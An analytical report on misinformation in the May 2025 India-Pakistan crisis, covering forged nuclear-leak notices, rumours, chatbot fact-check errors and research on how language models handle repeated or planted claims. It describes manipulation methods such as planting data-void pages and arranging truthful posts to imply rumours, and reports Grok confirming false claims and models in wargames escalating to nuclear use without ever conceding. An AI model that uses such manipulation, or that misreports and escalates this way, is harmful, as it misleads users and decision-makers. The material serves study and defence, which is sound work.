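Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of false reports in 2019. *A Computational Analysis of Polarization on Indian and Pakistani Social Media* (Tyagi, Field and colleagues, 2020) used hashtags to score 2.5 million tweets from 14 February to 4 March 2019 as for or against aggression. BJP politicians called for escalation more than politicians from other parties did. But the method measures attitudes, and a user can demand revenge without making a false claim. Its three-way labels for aggression also matched human judgement only 57% of the time.

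Khare, Shin and Singhal (2026), in *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)*, labelled 305,000 comments about six crises. They measured how much the mix of themes and feelings differed between crises, with zero meaning an identical mix. The difference was 0.007 between the Pulwama attack and the fighting of May 2025, and 0.206 between Pulwama and India's removal of Kashmir's special status later in 2019. People on Reddit therefore expressed nearly the same mix of themes and feelings about the two military crises, even though AI tools had made convincing fakes much easier to produce by 2025. Neither study can show whether a larger share of what people read in 2025 was false.

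### The supposed strike on Kirana Hills

The Kirana Hills lie about eight kilometres south-east of Sargodha airbase, and many people believe Pakistan stores nuclear warheads in tunnels there. India attacked the airbase on 10 May. When Air Marshal A.K. Bharti listed Sargodha among the targets at a briefing the next day, people online began to ask whether India had also hit the hills.

On 12 May, a journalist asked Bharti whether India had hit Kirana Hills. Alt News' *Viral memo confirming radiation leak in Pakistan is fake* quotes his answer: "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there." He also thanked the journalist for telling him that the hills housed a nuclear installation, and joked that "we did not know about it". The denial was clear, but the joke weakened it. The Free Press Journal's *Did India Strike Pakistan’s Alleged Nuclear Site Kirana Hills?* reports that some people took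 his reply as a veiled admission. Bharti also had good reason to deny hitting a nuclear store, whether or not India had done so.

Better evidence of an impact appeared in July. Damien Symon, a satellite-image analyst, posted a Google Earth picture from June 2025 and marked where he said an Indian strike had hit the hills. Business Today's *India struck Pakistan's nuclear warheads depot Kirana Hills during Op Sindoor* (2025) gives this as a sign of a possible "calibrated warning strike". The picture doesn't prove the headline's claim, because it shows that a mark existed in June, but not when it appeared or what made it. Even if an Indian missile made the mark on 10 May, the missile might have been meant for the airbase and gone astray, or Pakistani air defences might have damaged it on the way.

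Images from 9 May and 11 May would date the mark to within two days, and fragments from the site could identify the weapon. A map of the tunnels would show whether anything was beneath the mark, but Pakistan is unlikely to publish one. Something may well have hit the hillside, but no public evidence shows that India aimed at or damaged a warhead store.

### The forged notice of a radiation leak

CSOH noticed the radiation story on the night of 12 May, two days after the ceasefire. Around midnight, several large Indian accounts published nearly identical posts about a "medical emergency in Pakistan", with hospital photographs from the Covid-19 pandemic. The matching wording and timing suggest the accounts coordinated, though they could have copied one another quickly.

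A letter followed on 13 May, supposedly from Pakistan's Ministry of Climate Change, confirming a leak in the north of the country. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani site, found that one post containing it had more than 453,800 views. The letter had many faults:

- It came from a "National Radiological Safety Division", which does not exist. The Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority does that work.
- It gave the time of the leak as "24-55 hours".
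- The star in the government emblem had eight points instead of five, and the email address ended in "go.v.pk".
- It misspelled "Confidential", "Northern" and "Following", among many other words.
- It blamed a capsule of "Indium 192". A scientist told Alt News that no such source is available. Iridium-192, which has a similar name, is a radioactive material used in cancer treatment and for finding damage in structures.

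The best-known nuclear forgery of the crisis was one of the easiest to expose. Soch Fact Check thought its garbled words and distorted emblem were consistent with an AI image generator.

The letter would not have supported the story about the hills even if it had been genuine. As BOOM notes, it described a mechanical failure while workers were moving a capsule for industrial testing. It did not mention missiles or warheads. People who shared it with the words "Kirana Hills" either had not read it or did not care what it said. OpIndia, a right-wing Indian site, published an article about the letter while admitting that it "could well be fake".

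BOOM exposed the letter as fake on the day it appeared. Digital Rights Foundation's *Fact-check* (2025) reports that the ministry denied issuing it on 14 May. Malashenko's *Fact Check* (2025), from the United States, adds that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had announced nothing on its website, although according to the letter it had been informed.

### The American aircraft and the IAEA's statement

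Users of flight-tracking sites also noticed an aircraft with the registration N111SZ in Pakistani airspace. The EurAsian Times repeated claims that it belonged to an American nuclear emergency team. The United States does have such aircraft, and NNSA (2025), the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons, describes low flights over Las Vegas to measure natural background radiation. But a registration only identifies the airframe, so it doesn't show what instruments were on board or why the aircraft was flying. Nobody has published a flight plan or survey result that links this aircraft to a leak.

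On 13 May a journalist asked the US State Department whether it had sent a team to Pakistan, and the spokesman answered, "I have nothing to preview on that at this time." His answer left room for more speculation. According to BOOM's *Old Kazak Nuke Test Site Photos Falsely Shared As Pakistan's Kirana Hills* (2025), photographs that supposedly showed the team at work came from a former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

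On 15 May the IAEA told reporters that, "based on information available" to it, there had been "no radiation leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan" (The Week, *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan*, 2025). The Express Tribune reports that the agency gave BBC Urdu a slightly weaker statement, that no leak had been "detected", though the difference may come from translation.

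The IAEA has no stake in the conflict. The Wire's *No radiation leak or release from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* notes that the agency runs an emergency centre that coordinates international help after radiation accidents. Its statement is strong evidence against a large release from a reactor, but weaker evidence about a warhead store, because IAEA inspectors do not visit Pakistan's military nuclear sites. A missile that broke open a warhead could scatter uranium or plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion. Most of the radiation from those metals travels only a short way, so monitors in another country might detect nothing.

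The leak almost certainly did not happen. The only document describing one was a forgery, the photographs of patients and survey teams were old, and no monitoring station has reported unusual radiation.

### Earthquakes taken for nuclear tests

Three earthquakes shook Pakistan between 10 and 12 May. Some social media users concluded that Pakistan was testing nuclear weapons, and others that Indian missiles had set off an explosion at a nuclear site. In The Week's *Epicentre of Pak earthquake near geological faultline* (2025), O.P. Mishra, the director of India's National Center for Seismology, who had no obvious motive to protect Pakistan, rejected the idea of nuclear tests.

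Their size alone does not settle the matter. For a nuclear test buried in hard rock, seismologists often use a formula like

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the seismic magnitude and Y the explosive power in kilotons. A magnitude of 4.6, like that of the earthquake on 12 May, would correspond to a test of about 1.6 kilotons, which is small but possible. The formula does rule out Indian missiles as a direct cause. A warhead with 300 kilograms of explosive would produce a magnitude of about 1.8 if it exploded deep in rock, and less on the surface. A magnitude of 4.0 would take about 250 tonnes.

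The locations are much better evidence:

| | 10 May | 12 May |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Indian time | 01:44 | 13:26 |
| Position | 29.67° N, 66.10° E | 29.12° N, 67.26° E |
| Distance from Kirana Hills | About 680 km | About 610 km |
| Recorded depth | 10 km | 10 km |

The first column comes from one National Center for Seismology (2025) record and the second from another National Center for Seismology (2025) record, except for the distances, which were calculated from the coordinates. The timing also rules out a strike on the hills as the cause of the 01:44 earthquake. The earthquake came almost an hour before the first explosion at Nur Khan, and India attacked Sargodha after that explosion.

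The Week reported that Mishra placed the 12 May earthquake in Punjab, the province that contains the Kirana Hills, but his agency's coordinates are in Balochistan. Either Mishra or the reporter made a mistake. Someone looking for a cover-up could have cited the discrepancy, although an earthquake in Balochistan is far less suspicious.

Both records list a depth of exactly ten kilometres, a figure seismologists often enter when their data cannot fix the depth. A measured depth of ten kilometres would rule out a nuclear test, because no country tests weapons that deep, but the recorded depths are weaker evidence than they seem.

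The shape of the waves is a stronger test. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so every station first records a push away from the source, and the sideways "shear" waves are weak. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which pushes towards some stations, pulls away from others and produces strong shear waves. Seismologists used this kind of evidence after a similar rumour about Iran in 2024. One explains in The Debrief's *Online conspiracies linked an Iranian earthquake to a secret atomic bomb test* that the waves came from a fault where two plates were colliding. Mishra likewise told The Week that explosions have a distinct signature, but the centre's two public records do not include the wave traces that others would need to check for it.

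### Which instruments can settle these claims, and how fast

| Claim | What can test it | How soon | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear explosion | Seismometers in several countries | Minutes for a rough size and place, hours for a reviewed result | Very small explosions |
| A leak from a reactor | Radiation monitors at the site and downwind | Minutes at the site, up to a day or more abroad | A small leak inside a building |
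| Material from a broken warhead | Survey teams or low-flying aircraft | Hours, once Pakistan lets them in | Contamination in a sealed tunnel |
| A missile hit on the hills | Satellite images from before and after | Hours to days, depending on orbits and cloud | Damage underground |
| A government notice | A call to the ministry | Minutes, if someone answers | Whether the ministry is being honest |

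Seismic waves travel at several kilometres a second, so a station 1,000 kilometres away records an explosion after about two minutes. Airborne radioactive material travels only as fast as the wind. Sargodha is less than 200 kilometres from India, so a westerly wind of 20 kilometres an hour would carry material from a large release across the border in under ten hours. Indian monitors could have checked the worst versions of the rumour within a day.

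Public answers came much more slowly than the instruments allowed. The IAEA issued its statement three days after the posts about radiation. On 10 May, Pakistan and India agreed to cease fire within 13 hours of the first explosion at Nur Khan. In a crisis that moved that quickly, a statement that took three days would have come too late.

### Did a false report change an official decision?

False reports did lead governments to make decisions about information. India's home ministry warned television channels in an advisory that dramatised coverage could hamper the emergency services. India blocked thousands of accounts on X, and Pakistan lifted its own ban on the platform on 7 May, partly to answer Indian claims, according to media in both countries. If Chauhan's estimate is right, soldiers also spent time rebutting false reports.

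No public evidence shows that a false post or broadcast led either side to fire a weapon, hold fire or change its nuclear readiness. Rijiju's post shows that the Karachi story reached a minister, but he was responsible for parliamentary affairs and minorities, not defence. An official falsehood, Pakistan's denial of its drone raids, came closest to having a military effect, but there is no proof that the resulting pressure on Pakistan's leaders to retaliate changed their plans.

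The lack of evidence that officers acted on a fake is only weak evidence that none did. Officers who had done so would be embarrassed to admit it, and the logs that could reveal it are secret. The hoax telephone call of 2008 became known because diplomats had to resolve it. That call reached the president directly, whereas officials can compare a post on X with their own reports before passing it on.

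False reports about the other side were more dangerous because they were harder to check. Pakistan's commanders could find out within minutes whether Karachi port was burning or a warhead store was leaking, but India's commanders and the Americans could not. Zee News and other Indian outlets falsely reported that Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, was under arrest after a coup. An Indian analyst who believed this might have feared that nobody controlled Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Nothing suggests that anyone in the Indian government believed it.

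Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for SIPRI, is more pessimistic, writing that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly with a direct nuclear confrontation. He cites a magazine article about sensational coverage and Chauhan's remarks about the effort spent on rebuttals. These show that false material was plentiful and a nuisance, but not that it reached anyone who could order an attack, and Wan does not describe how a fake video would lead to such an order. He also warns that similar efforts could "more successfully" obscure events in a future crisis, which suggests that he does not think they did so in this one.

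The emphasis on AI is also hard to support, since at least half of BOOM's fact-checks on the conflict did not concern AI. His colleague Matt Korda, quoted by ThePrint, warned about "third-party disinformation" together with strikes on military sites, and did not single out AI. But the radiation campaign and the forged letter appeared only after the ceasefire. South Asian Voices mentions Indian television reports of a strike on a nuclear base but does not say when they aired. If they aired on the morning of 10 May, they would fit Korda's warning much better than the radiation posts do.

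Wan's argument is stronger as a warning about the next crisis. A convincing video of a Pakistani general announcing that the army was moving warheads, released in the hour after the strike on Nur Khan, would have been far harder to dismiss than a misspelled letter three days later. To check the claim, India would have had to ask Pakistan, and a Pakistani call on the military hotline went unanswered that morning.

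## How automated tools judge contested reports

In May 2025 a video of a large roadside fire circulated with a caption that Indian missiles had "reportedly" hit a road near Nur Khan airbase. Full Fact's *Clip of 2023 fire falsely shared as Indian missile attack* (2025) found that the video had been online since December 2023, when people shared it as a fire near the same base. This report would be hard for software to reject because the place may well be right and India did strike the base on 10 May, so only the date and the cause are wrong.

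*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a 2026 survey, describes how analysts use language models on public material: to write search queries, pick out names and places, combine sources and draft reports. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) also concludes that demonstrations of these tools have far outpaced tests of their reliability. Neither India nor Pakistan has published details of such a system, but a typical one would process the video roughly as follows:

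1. Collection: a program searches for terms such as "Nur Khan". The caption contains them, and the most widely shared copies are the easiest to find.
2. Translation: a second program turns Hindi and Urdu captions into English. If it drops the word "reportedly", a rumour becomes a statement.
3. Removal of duplicates: the software merges posts with nearly identical text. Reworded captions stay separate and look like several witnesses.
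4. Source rating: each post gets a score based on who published it. A television channel that reposts the video lends it the channel's score, although nobody from the channel saw the fire.
5. Summary: a language model condenses the posts into "several sources report missile strikes near Nur Khan". If another tool matches the road to a map, the summary may add that imagery confirms the location.
6. Alert: the score passes a threshold, and an officer receives one sentence and a number instead of the posts.

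Source rating can also go wrong for the simpler reason that a tool was built for a different subject. *OSINT or BULLSHINT?* (2025) estimated how much misinformation there was in posts about the war in Ukraine by averaging the scores of two ready-made classifiers, one of which was built to detect misinformation about COVID-19. Together they rated 9.2% of the posts as fairly certain misinformation, but a classifier trained on claims about vaccines has little basis for judging claims about missiles.

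### What Grok told users in May 2025

Many people on X tried to check reports by asking Grok, the platform's chatbot, which had become free to all users in March 2025. Arab News' *How AI chatbot Grok sowed misinformation during India-Pakistan military conflict* (2025) reports that Grok misidentified old footage of Khartoum airport as a missile strike on Nur Khan, and footage of a burning building in Nepal as "likely" showing Pakistan's response to Indian strikes.

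Chowdhury (2025) collected more errors for BOOM in *Why Grok's AI Fact-Checks On Operation Sindoor Cannot Be Trusted*. Grok mistook a video game clip for a real dogfight and wildfires in Chile for an Indian attack on the Pakistani city of Sialkot. When a user asked about the altered video in which Pakistan's military spokesman seemed to admit losing two jets, Grok said there was "no evidence suggesting it is AI-generated". It cited the video's agreement with official statements in the press.

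A user falsely presented footage of the Philadelphia plane crash as an Indian naval strike on Karachi port. *When AI gets it wrong* (Dheeshma, 2025) reports that Grok backed the claim, citing Indian media, damage estimates and statements from the port. But the media outlets had taken the story from X, and the port blames its statement on hackers, so Grok was treating several versions of one rumour as support for it. Human volunteers did better on at least one copy of the footage, which ISD says had a Community Note within 40 minutes.

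A chatbot can also reject a false claim but give the wrong reason. Perplexity, an AI search service, misidentified a picture of a supposedly destroyed Indian airbase as a fire at a chemical factory in Rajasthan. The picture was AI-generated and showed no real event.

These cases do not show how often Grok was wrong. Chowdhury notes that many of its answers were accurate, and nobody has published a random sample of them. However, the errors continued in later wars. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's answers from June 2025. According to Al-Monitor (2025), the study found that Grok switched between confirming and denying damage to an airport in an AI-made video, sometimes within a minute. In 2026, Grok attributed footage of a strike in Minab, Iran, to a 2014 school attack in Pakistan, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026).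 Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* reports that Grok also repeatedly called a genuine photograph AI-generated.

### Five reports, or one report five times

The Karachi error is the same kind of double counting as in the example of the embassy reports from 2019. Take an alert about an attack on a nuclear site, with starting odds of 1 to 99, or a 1% chance that the attack is real. Each report is three times likelier to appear if the attack is real than if it is not. After k independent reports, the odds are (1/99) × 3ᵏ, so

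P(attack) = 3ᵏ / (3ᵏ + 99)

| Reports counted as independent | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 71% |

Five independent reports raise the chance to about 71%, but five copies of one report raise it to only about 3%, because the last four add no evidence. A system that sends an alert at 50% would therefore send a false alert if it counted the copies as independent reports. Merging too many reports is also dangerous, because a program that treated five real witnesses as one would give 3% when the evidence justified 71%, and would send no alert.

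Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how well a standard filter recognises copies by comparing overlapping five-word sequences. It linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. If someone publishes a false report and four lightly edited copies, the chance that the filter misses at least one copy is 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%, assuming independent misses. The filter would miss all four copies if they were reworded, which would raise the estimate to 71%. Translation probably has a similar effect, since two programs rarely translate a caption in the same words.

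Copying is also normal when nobody is trying to deceive. Of 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019, the filter found that 18.9% had near-copies at other outlets, mostly because the outlets shared an owner or a news agency.

The researchers also built a filter that checks for new names, numbers and dates, regardless of wording. It caught between 81% and 91% of the machine-written rewrites, depending on the model that wrote them, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But when journalists wrote their own articles from a shared source, it identified just 17% of the pairs. Ten television channels elaborating on one post would be closer to this harder case.

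### Language models and repeated claims

A language model could in principle detect copies that a filter misses. Metales and colleagues tested this with 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could not rely on information from their training. The table gives the share of claims each model labelled true.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they are one wire story |
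|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and mostly disregarded the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rise from one report to three copies was not statistically significant, but it accepted the claim every time when the three reports were worded differently. With the note, it accepted no false claims but also rejected all the true ones. A model that was counting sources would have given the same answer as it did for a single report. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have treated the note as a warning not to believe the claim at all, which could suppress a true report of an attack.

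Rating sources does not solve the problem of repetition. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families conflicting facts from different sources. The models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. When the researchers repeated the social media account's version, the models switched to it, although no new source had appeared. Telling the models to disregard repetition helped only partly. Retraining one small model, Gemma-3-4B, cut the effect by up to 79%.

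### Planted pages and persuasive agents

Newer models have also accepted planted evidence. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with six AI agents in a simulated network with a searchable web. One agent had instructions to promote a made-up claim. The other five exchanged messages, kept notes and, if they accepted the claim, published articles supporting it. The researchers tested 540 claims over ten rounds.

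When asked about the claims alone, the proprietary models accepted fewer than 3%. After ten rounds in the network, GPT-5.5 agents accepted 50%, Claude Opus 5 agents 40%, Claude Sonnet 5 agents 35% and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents 88%. Removing the promoter halfway through tests with two smaller models made almost no difference, because its articles and the agents' notes remained.

The claims were about invented things, so no agent could find a page that contradicted them. This makes the test harder than most research tasks, but fairly close to the first hour after a reported strike on a closed military site. Reminding agents to think independently lowered acceptance of the claims only from 84% to 80%, while sending every agent a specific correction lowered it to 28%. In a crisis, however, someone would have to know the truth before they could send such a correction.

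Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, ran a similar test on the real internet. They published 56 web pages of harmless invented claims on subjects with little reliable information, which they call data voids. Some of the claims concerned recent events, because rumours can fill the gap before officials or journalists publish anything. They then questioned ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Sonar Pro. The planted pages turned up in 31% of answers, and in 42% when search engines could find them more easily. Only 26.8% of the planted material that the models used or cited came with a warning. Phrasing the questions sceptically helped only slightly.

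In a separate test, ChatGPT was more likely to retrieve pages with technical terms and statistics. Someone forging a notice about a radiation leak could therefore make ChatGPT more likely to retrieve it by adding plausible measurements.

### True posts that add up to a false story

Checking each post for accuracy may not be enough to prevent an unsupported conclusion. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, arranged truthful posts from six news events to hint at an unsupported rumour. In one case, the posts described hostages in a Sydney café and separately mentioned a count of 13 people. The model concluded there were 13 hostages.

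In a test of 14 models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families on 1,090 rumours, 12 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five agents voted or another model reviewed their work. The test measured only whether the posts supported a rumour, so some of the accepted rumours may have been true.

The events of 10 May 2025 would suit this technique. India hit Nur Khan air base, the base is just over a mile from the Strategic Plans Division, and Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority. All three statements are true. A summary that combined them into "India attacked Pakistan's nuclear command" would be false, but a fact-checker who examined the three statements separately would find no errors. Hu and colleagues also built a program that checks whether any post directly supports the conclusion. Giving its assessment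 to four models raised the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points.

Adding a check does not guarantee that a model will act on the result. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models proposed answers to problems in eight subjects. In a set of logic problems, the models adopted between 93% and 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models were particularly likely to follow a false claim when it arrived as the official output of a lookup tool. Claims arrive in a similar way when one program in a pipeline passes its conclusions to the next. A safer design would use ordinary software to block any claim that fails a check before it reaches the summarising model.

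### Detecting AI-made pictures and video

Image detectors do well on pictures from generators they have been trained to recognise. *TerraDiT* (2026), which presents a program for making satellite pictures, trained a very simple detector separately for each of several generators. On pictures from one of them, SDXL, the detector scored between 93 and 99 out of 100. The test did not include pictures from generators the detector had not been trained on, and a forger could use one of those.

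Detectors of AI-generated images perform worse on pictures from unfamiliar generators. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) concluded that it is not, finding that detectors with reported accuracy above 95% did much worse in realistic tests. *AI-GenBench* (2025) likewise describes pictures from known generators as relatively easy to detect and those from new generators as the real challenge. The problem remained in November 2026, when Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening*. Each generator leaves a characteristic pattern in the fine noise of its pictures, and detectors tend to learn that pattern. Evening out the noise before training improved detection of pictures from unfamiliar generators by 12.6% on average.

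Satellite pictures need their own detectors. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) points out that programs that look for unnatural blinking or skin don't work on a picture of an airbase. It compared two kinds of neural network on about 134,000 real and AI-made satellite images, and lists repeated textures and abrupt changes in terrain as signs of a fake. Newer generators may not leave the same signs.

All these tests used still images, so their scores do not apply to video. A detector can also examine a video's movement and sound, but social media platforms compress video heavily, which can destroy fine traces.

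Most of the false reports about the conflict that BOOM checked in May 2025 did not involve AI, so even a perfect detector of AI-generated content would have missed them. It would have correctly labelled the Khartoum footage as real, and a poorly designed pipeline could have counted that label as evidence of a strike on Nur Khan. Matching footage against an archive of older videos would have been more useful, since the video of the roadside fire had been online for 17 months.

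### Herbert Lin's argument about nuclear escalation

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, set out the case that AI-corrupted information raises nuclear risk in an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 2026. Its opening, in Stanford FSI's *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, and a longer extract in Genetic Literacy Project's *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* give these steps:

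1. Language models make large amounts of convincing false material with little expertise, so more people can produce it.
2. Analysts have to treat plausible false leads as potentially meaningful, which uses up their time.
3. Officials with less time and more noise think less carefully and rely more on their biases.
4. False material therefore influences early assessments and crisis briefings.
5. A false report of a very unlikely event can then trigger a decision with enormous consequences.

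Evidence from the 2025 crisis supports the first two steps. Forgers used AI, and by General Chauhan's account false reports took up some of the Indian military's time. The experiments with language models make the fourth step more plausible if analysts use such tools to prepare briefings. But no public evidence from the crisis supports the fifth, and Lin's statement that synthetic content often has more impact than traditional intelligence goes well beyond what anyone has shown about May 2025.

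Lin illustrates the danger with three hypothetical scenarios. Drollette (2026), in *Introduction*, argues that they are realistic, pointing to Russia's false claims in October 2022 that Ukraine was about to use a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. According to the account Drollette cites, Vladimir Putin promoted the story with deepfakes and other disinformation. This is a serious precedent for nuclear disinformation but a weaker one for AI, because a president can get other governments' attention for a false claim without synthetic video.

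### Can military sensors correct the error?

One could reply to Lin that commanders rely on radar, satellites and classified reports instead of social media. These sources should correct an inflated estimate if they would probably detect a real attack, as the repeated-source example shows. Suppose a program has mistaken five copies of one report for five separate reports and put the chance of an attack at 71%. Suppose also that the country's own sensors never give a false alarm. If they would detect such an attack 95% of the time but detect nothing, the chance falls to about 11%. If they would detect it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 66%.

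The first case resembles a rumour about a country's own sites. The second resembles a rumour about the other side's hidden preparations, and the reply to Lin is much weaker there. The reply also holds only if the secret channel is independent. If an intelligence officer has read the same posts and put them in a classified report, the report only repeats them, although its classification makes it look more authoritative.

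Public material can also influence nuclear decisions indirectly. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that image-recognition systems and language models outside the nuclear command can amplify other inputs to nuclear decisions. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) adds that corrupted training data could distort the output of decision-support tools. Both dangers exist even if humans control every launch. The title of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* rejects the fear of a machine starting a war, but a person who acts on a bad summary can still make the mistake that worries Lin.

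Automated checking could reduce the risk as well. Metales and colleagues inserted false claims into 15,084 real news articles and tested whether the language model phi4 accepted them. Showing phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies cut the share of false claims it accepted from around 60% to 9% for plain copies and 14% for rewrites, but it still accepted 34% when the rewrites contained invented details. The filtering also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. Losing one true report in ten might be tolerable in a news digest, but not in a system meant to warn of an attack, unless an analyst can still see the reports that were filtered out.

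The reliability of these tools also depends on the kind of question. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested language models on the 2026 Middle East conflict, using only information that was public at each moment. The models were generally more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous politics involving many parties. If the same holds in South Asia, such tools could help establish when someone first posted a video of a fire near Nur Khan, but they would be much less reliable on what India meant by attacking the base.

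## Machine advice and human reliance on it

On 6 October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who had run the Indian Army's information systems during the May fighting, told reporters how the army had used AI in Operation Sindoor, India's name for its campaign. He said the army had used about 23 software applications to combine operational, intelligence and logistics information. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), AI tools, including small language models, helped assess threats, analyse intelligence and review "what has transpired in the last three hours". If Sahni is right, Indian commanders were already reading accounts of the crisis written partly by software.

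### What the Indian Army's accuracy figure measures

Sahni also gave an accuracy figure for a program trained on 26 years of recorded Pakistani radio and radar signals. Rediff quotes him as saying "over 90 per cent", while ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* and The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* both quote 94%. The signal records showed where each piece of equipment had been and which unit it belonged to. The program combined them with live feeds from drones, radars and satellites, and could estimate where a gun or missile unit would be.

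ThePrint summarized this as "pinpoint targeting with 94% accuracy", but the figure was for locating guns, not hitting them. None of the three reports explains how the army measured the figure or how close an estimate had to be to count as correct. If 94% of the reported positions were right, a list of 50 launchers would contain about three errors. The figure would not measure how many launchers the program had missed. The army could support its claim by comparing the estimates with satellite images taken on the same day.

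Accuracy may also have varied during the fighting. Most of the 26 years were peaceful, and a unit that scatters for fear of attack no longer follows its old habits. The Tribune also reports that the army modified its signals-intelligence application "in record time" during the operation, which cannot have left much time for testing.

"We can track all of that," Sahni said of Pakistan's sensors and the units they served. A Pakistani planner might worry that the program tracked nuclear-capable missiles, though Sahni did not say so. In its 2025 paper on military AI, SIPRI warns that AI in conventional forces can make an attack seem more likely to succeed to both the side that has the AI and its adversary. An exaggerated accuracy claim could therefore alarm Pakistan as much as a true one.

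Sahni said humans stayed involved in decisions throughout the operation. According to the Nagaland Post, he also called robust frameworks for testing and ethical governance a priority, which suggests the army did not yet consider its own complete. He expected a military language model to be working within six months. In October 2026 the armed forces signed a five-year agreement with Sarvam, an Indian AI company. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) both list decision support among the agreement's purposes.

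Pakistan's side is harder to describe. The data link that Haider credits with combining its air force's information could work without any AI.

Nothing in the reports of Sahni's briefing indicates that the army's tools are used in nuclear decision-making. India and Pakistan are among seven nuclear-armed states that have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Such a promise covers the decision itself but would not prevent software from writing the summary a prime minister reads before deciding.

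### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, making 21 in all. A turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and how far it could trust the other side's statements.
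2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and separately chose an action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities.
4. The game software revealed both actions and moved territory towards the side that had escalated further. Each nuclear action also had a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that made it more extreme.

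At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear hints. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2.

No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. One of those options was to stop fighting and propose a ceasefire. India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire in May 2025 after four days of fighting.

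The rules account for part of this. A player won outright by gaining enough territory, and gained territory by escalating further than the opponent. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but no rule penalised a player for killing civilians, and no third country could mediate. Conceding usually meant losing territory, which makes the absence of concessions, which Payne finds "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", less puzzling.

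The scenario texts also encouraged escalation. One told models that the side striking first "will likely survive and dominate" and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that then launched a nuclear attack was following its briefing. Another told models that defeat would destroy their government and that "all options must be considered".

Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, only certain scenarios had deadlines, including the two just quoted, so Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The rules cannot fully explain the results either, because models playing under the same rules behaved differently.

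Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models with multiple-choice questions instead. Each of their 76 escalation scenarios offered five choices: no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. They put each of nine real nuclear-armed states into the same scenarios and asked every question five times. They collected about 380,000 answers, including those to questions on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

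| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Games of up to 40 turns | Single questions |
| Countries | Two fictional powers | Nine real states |
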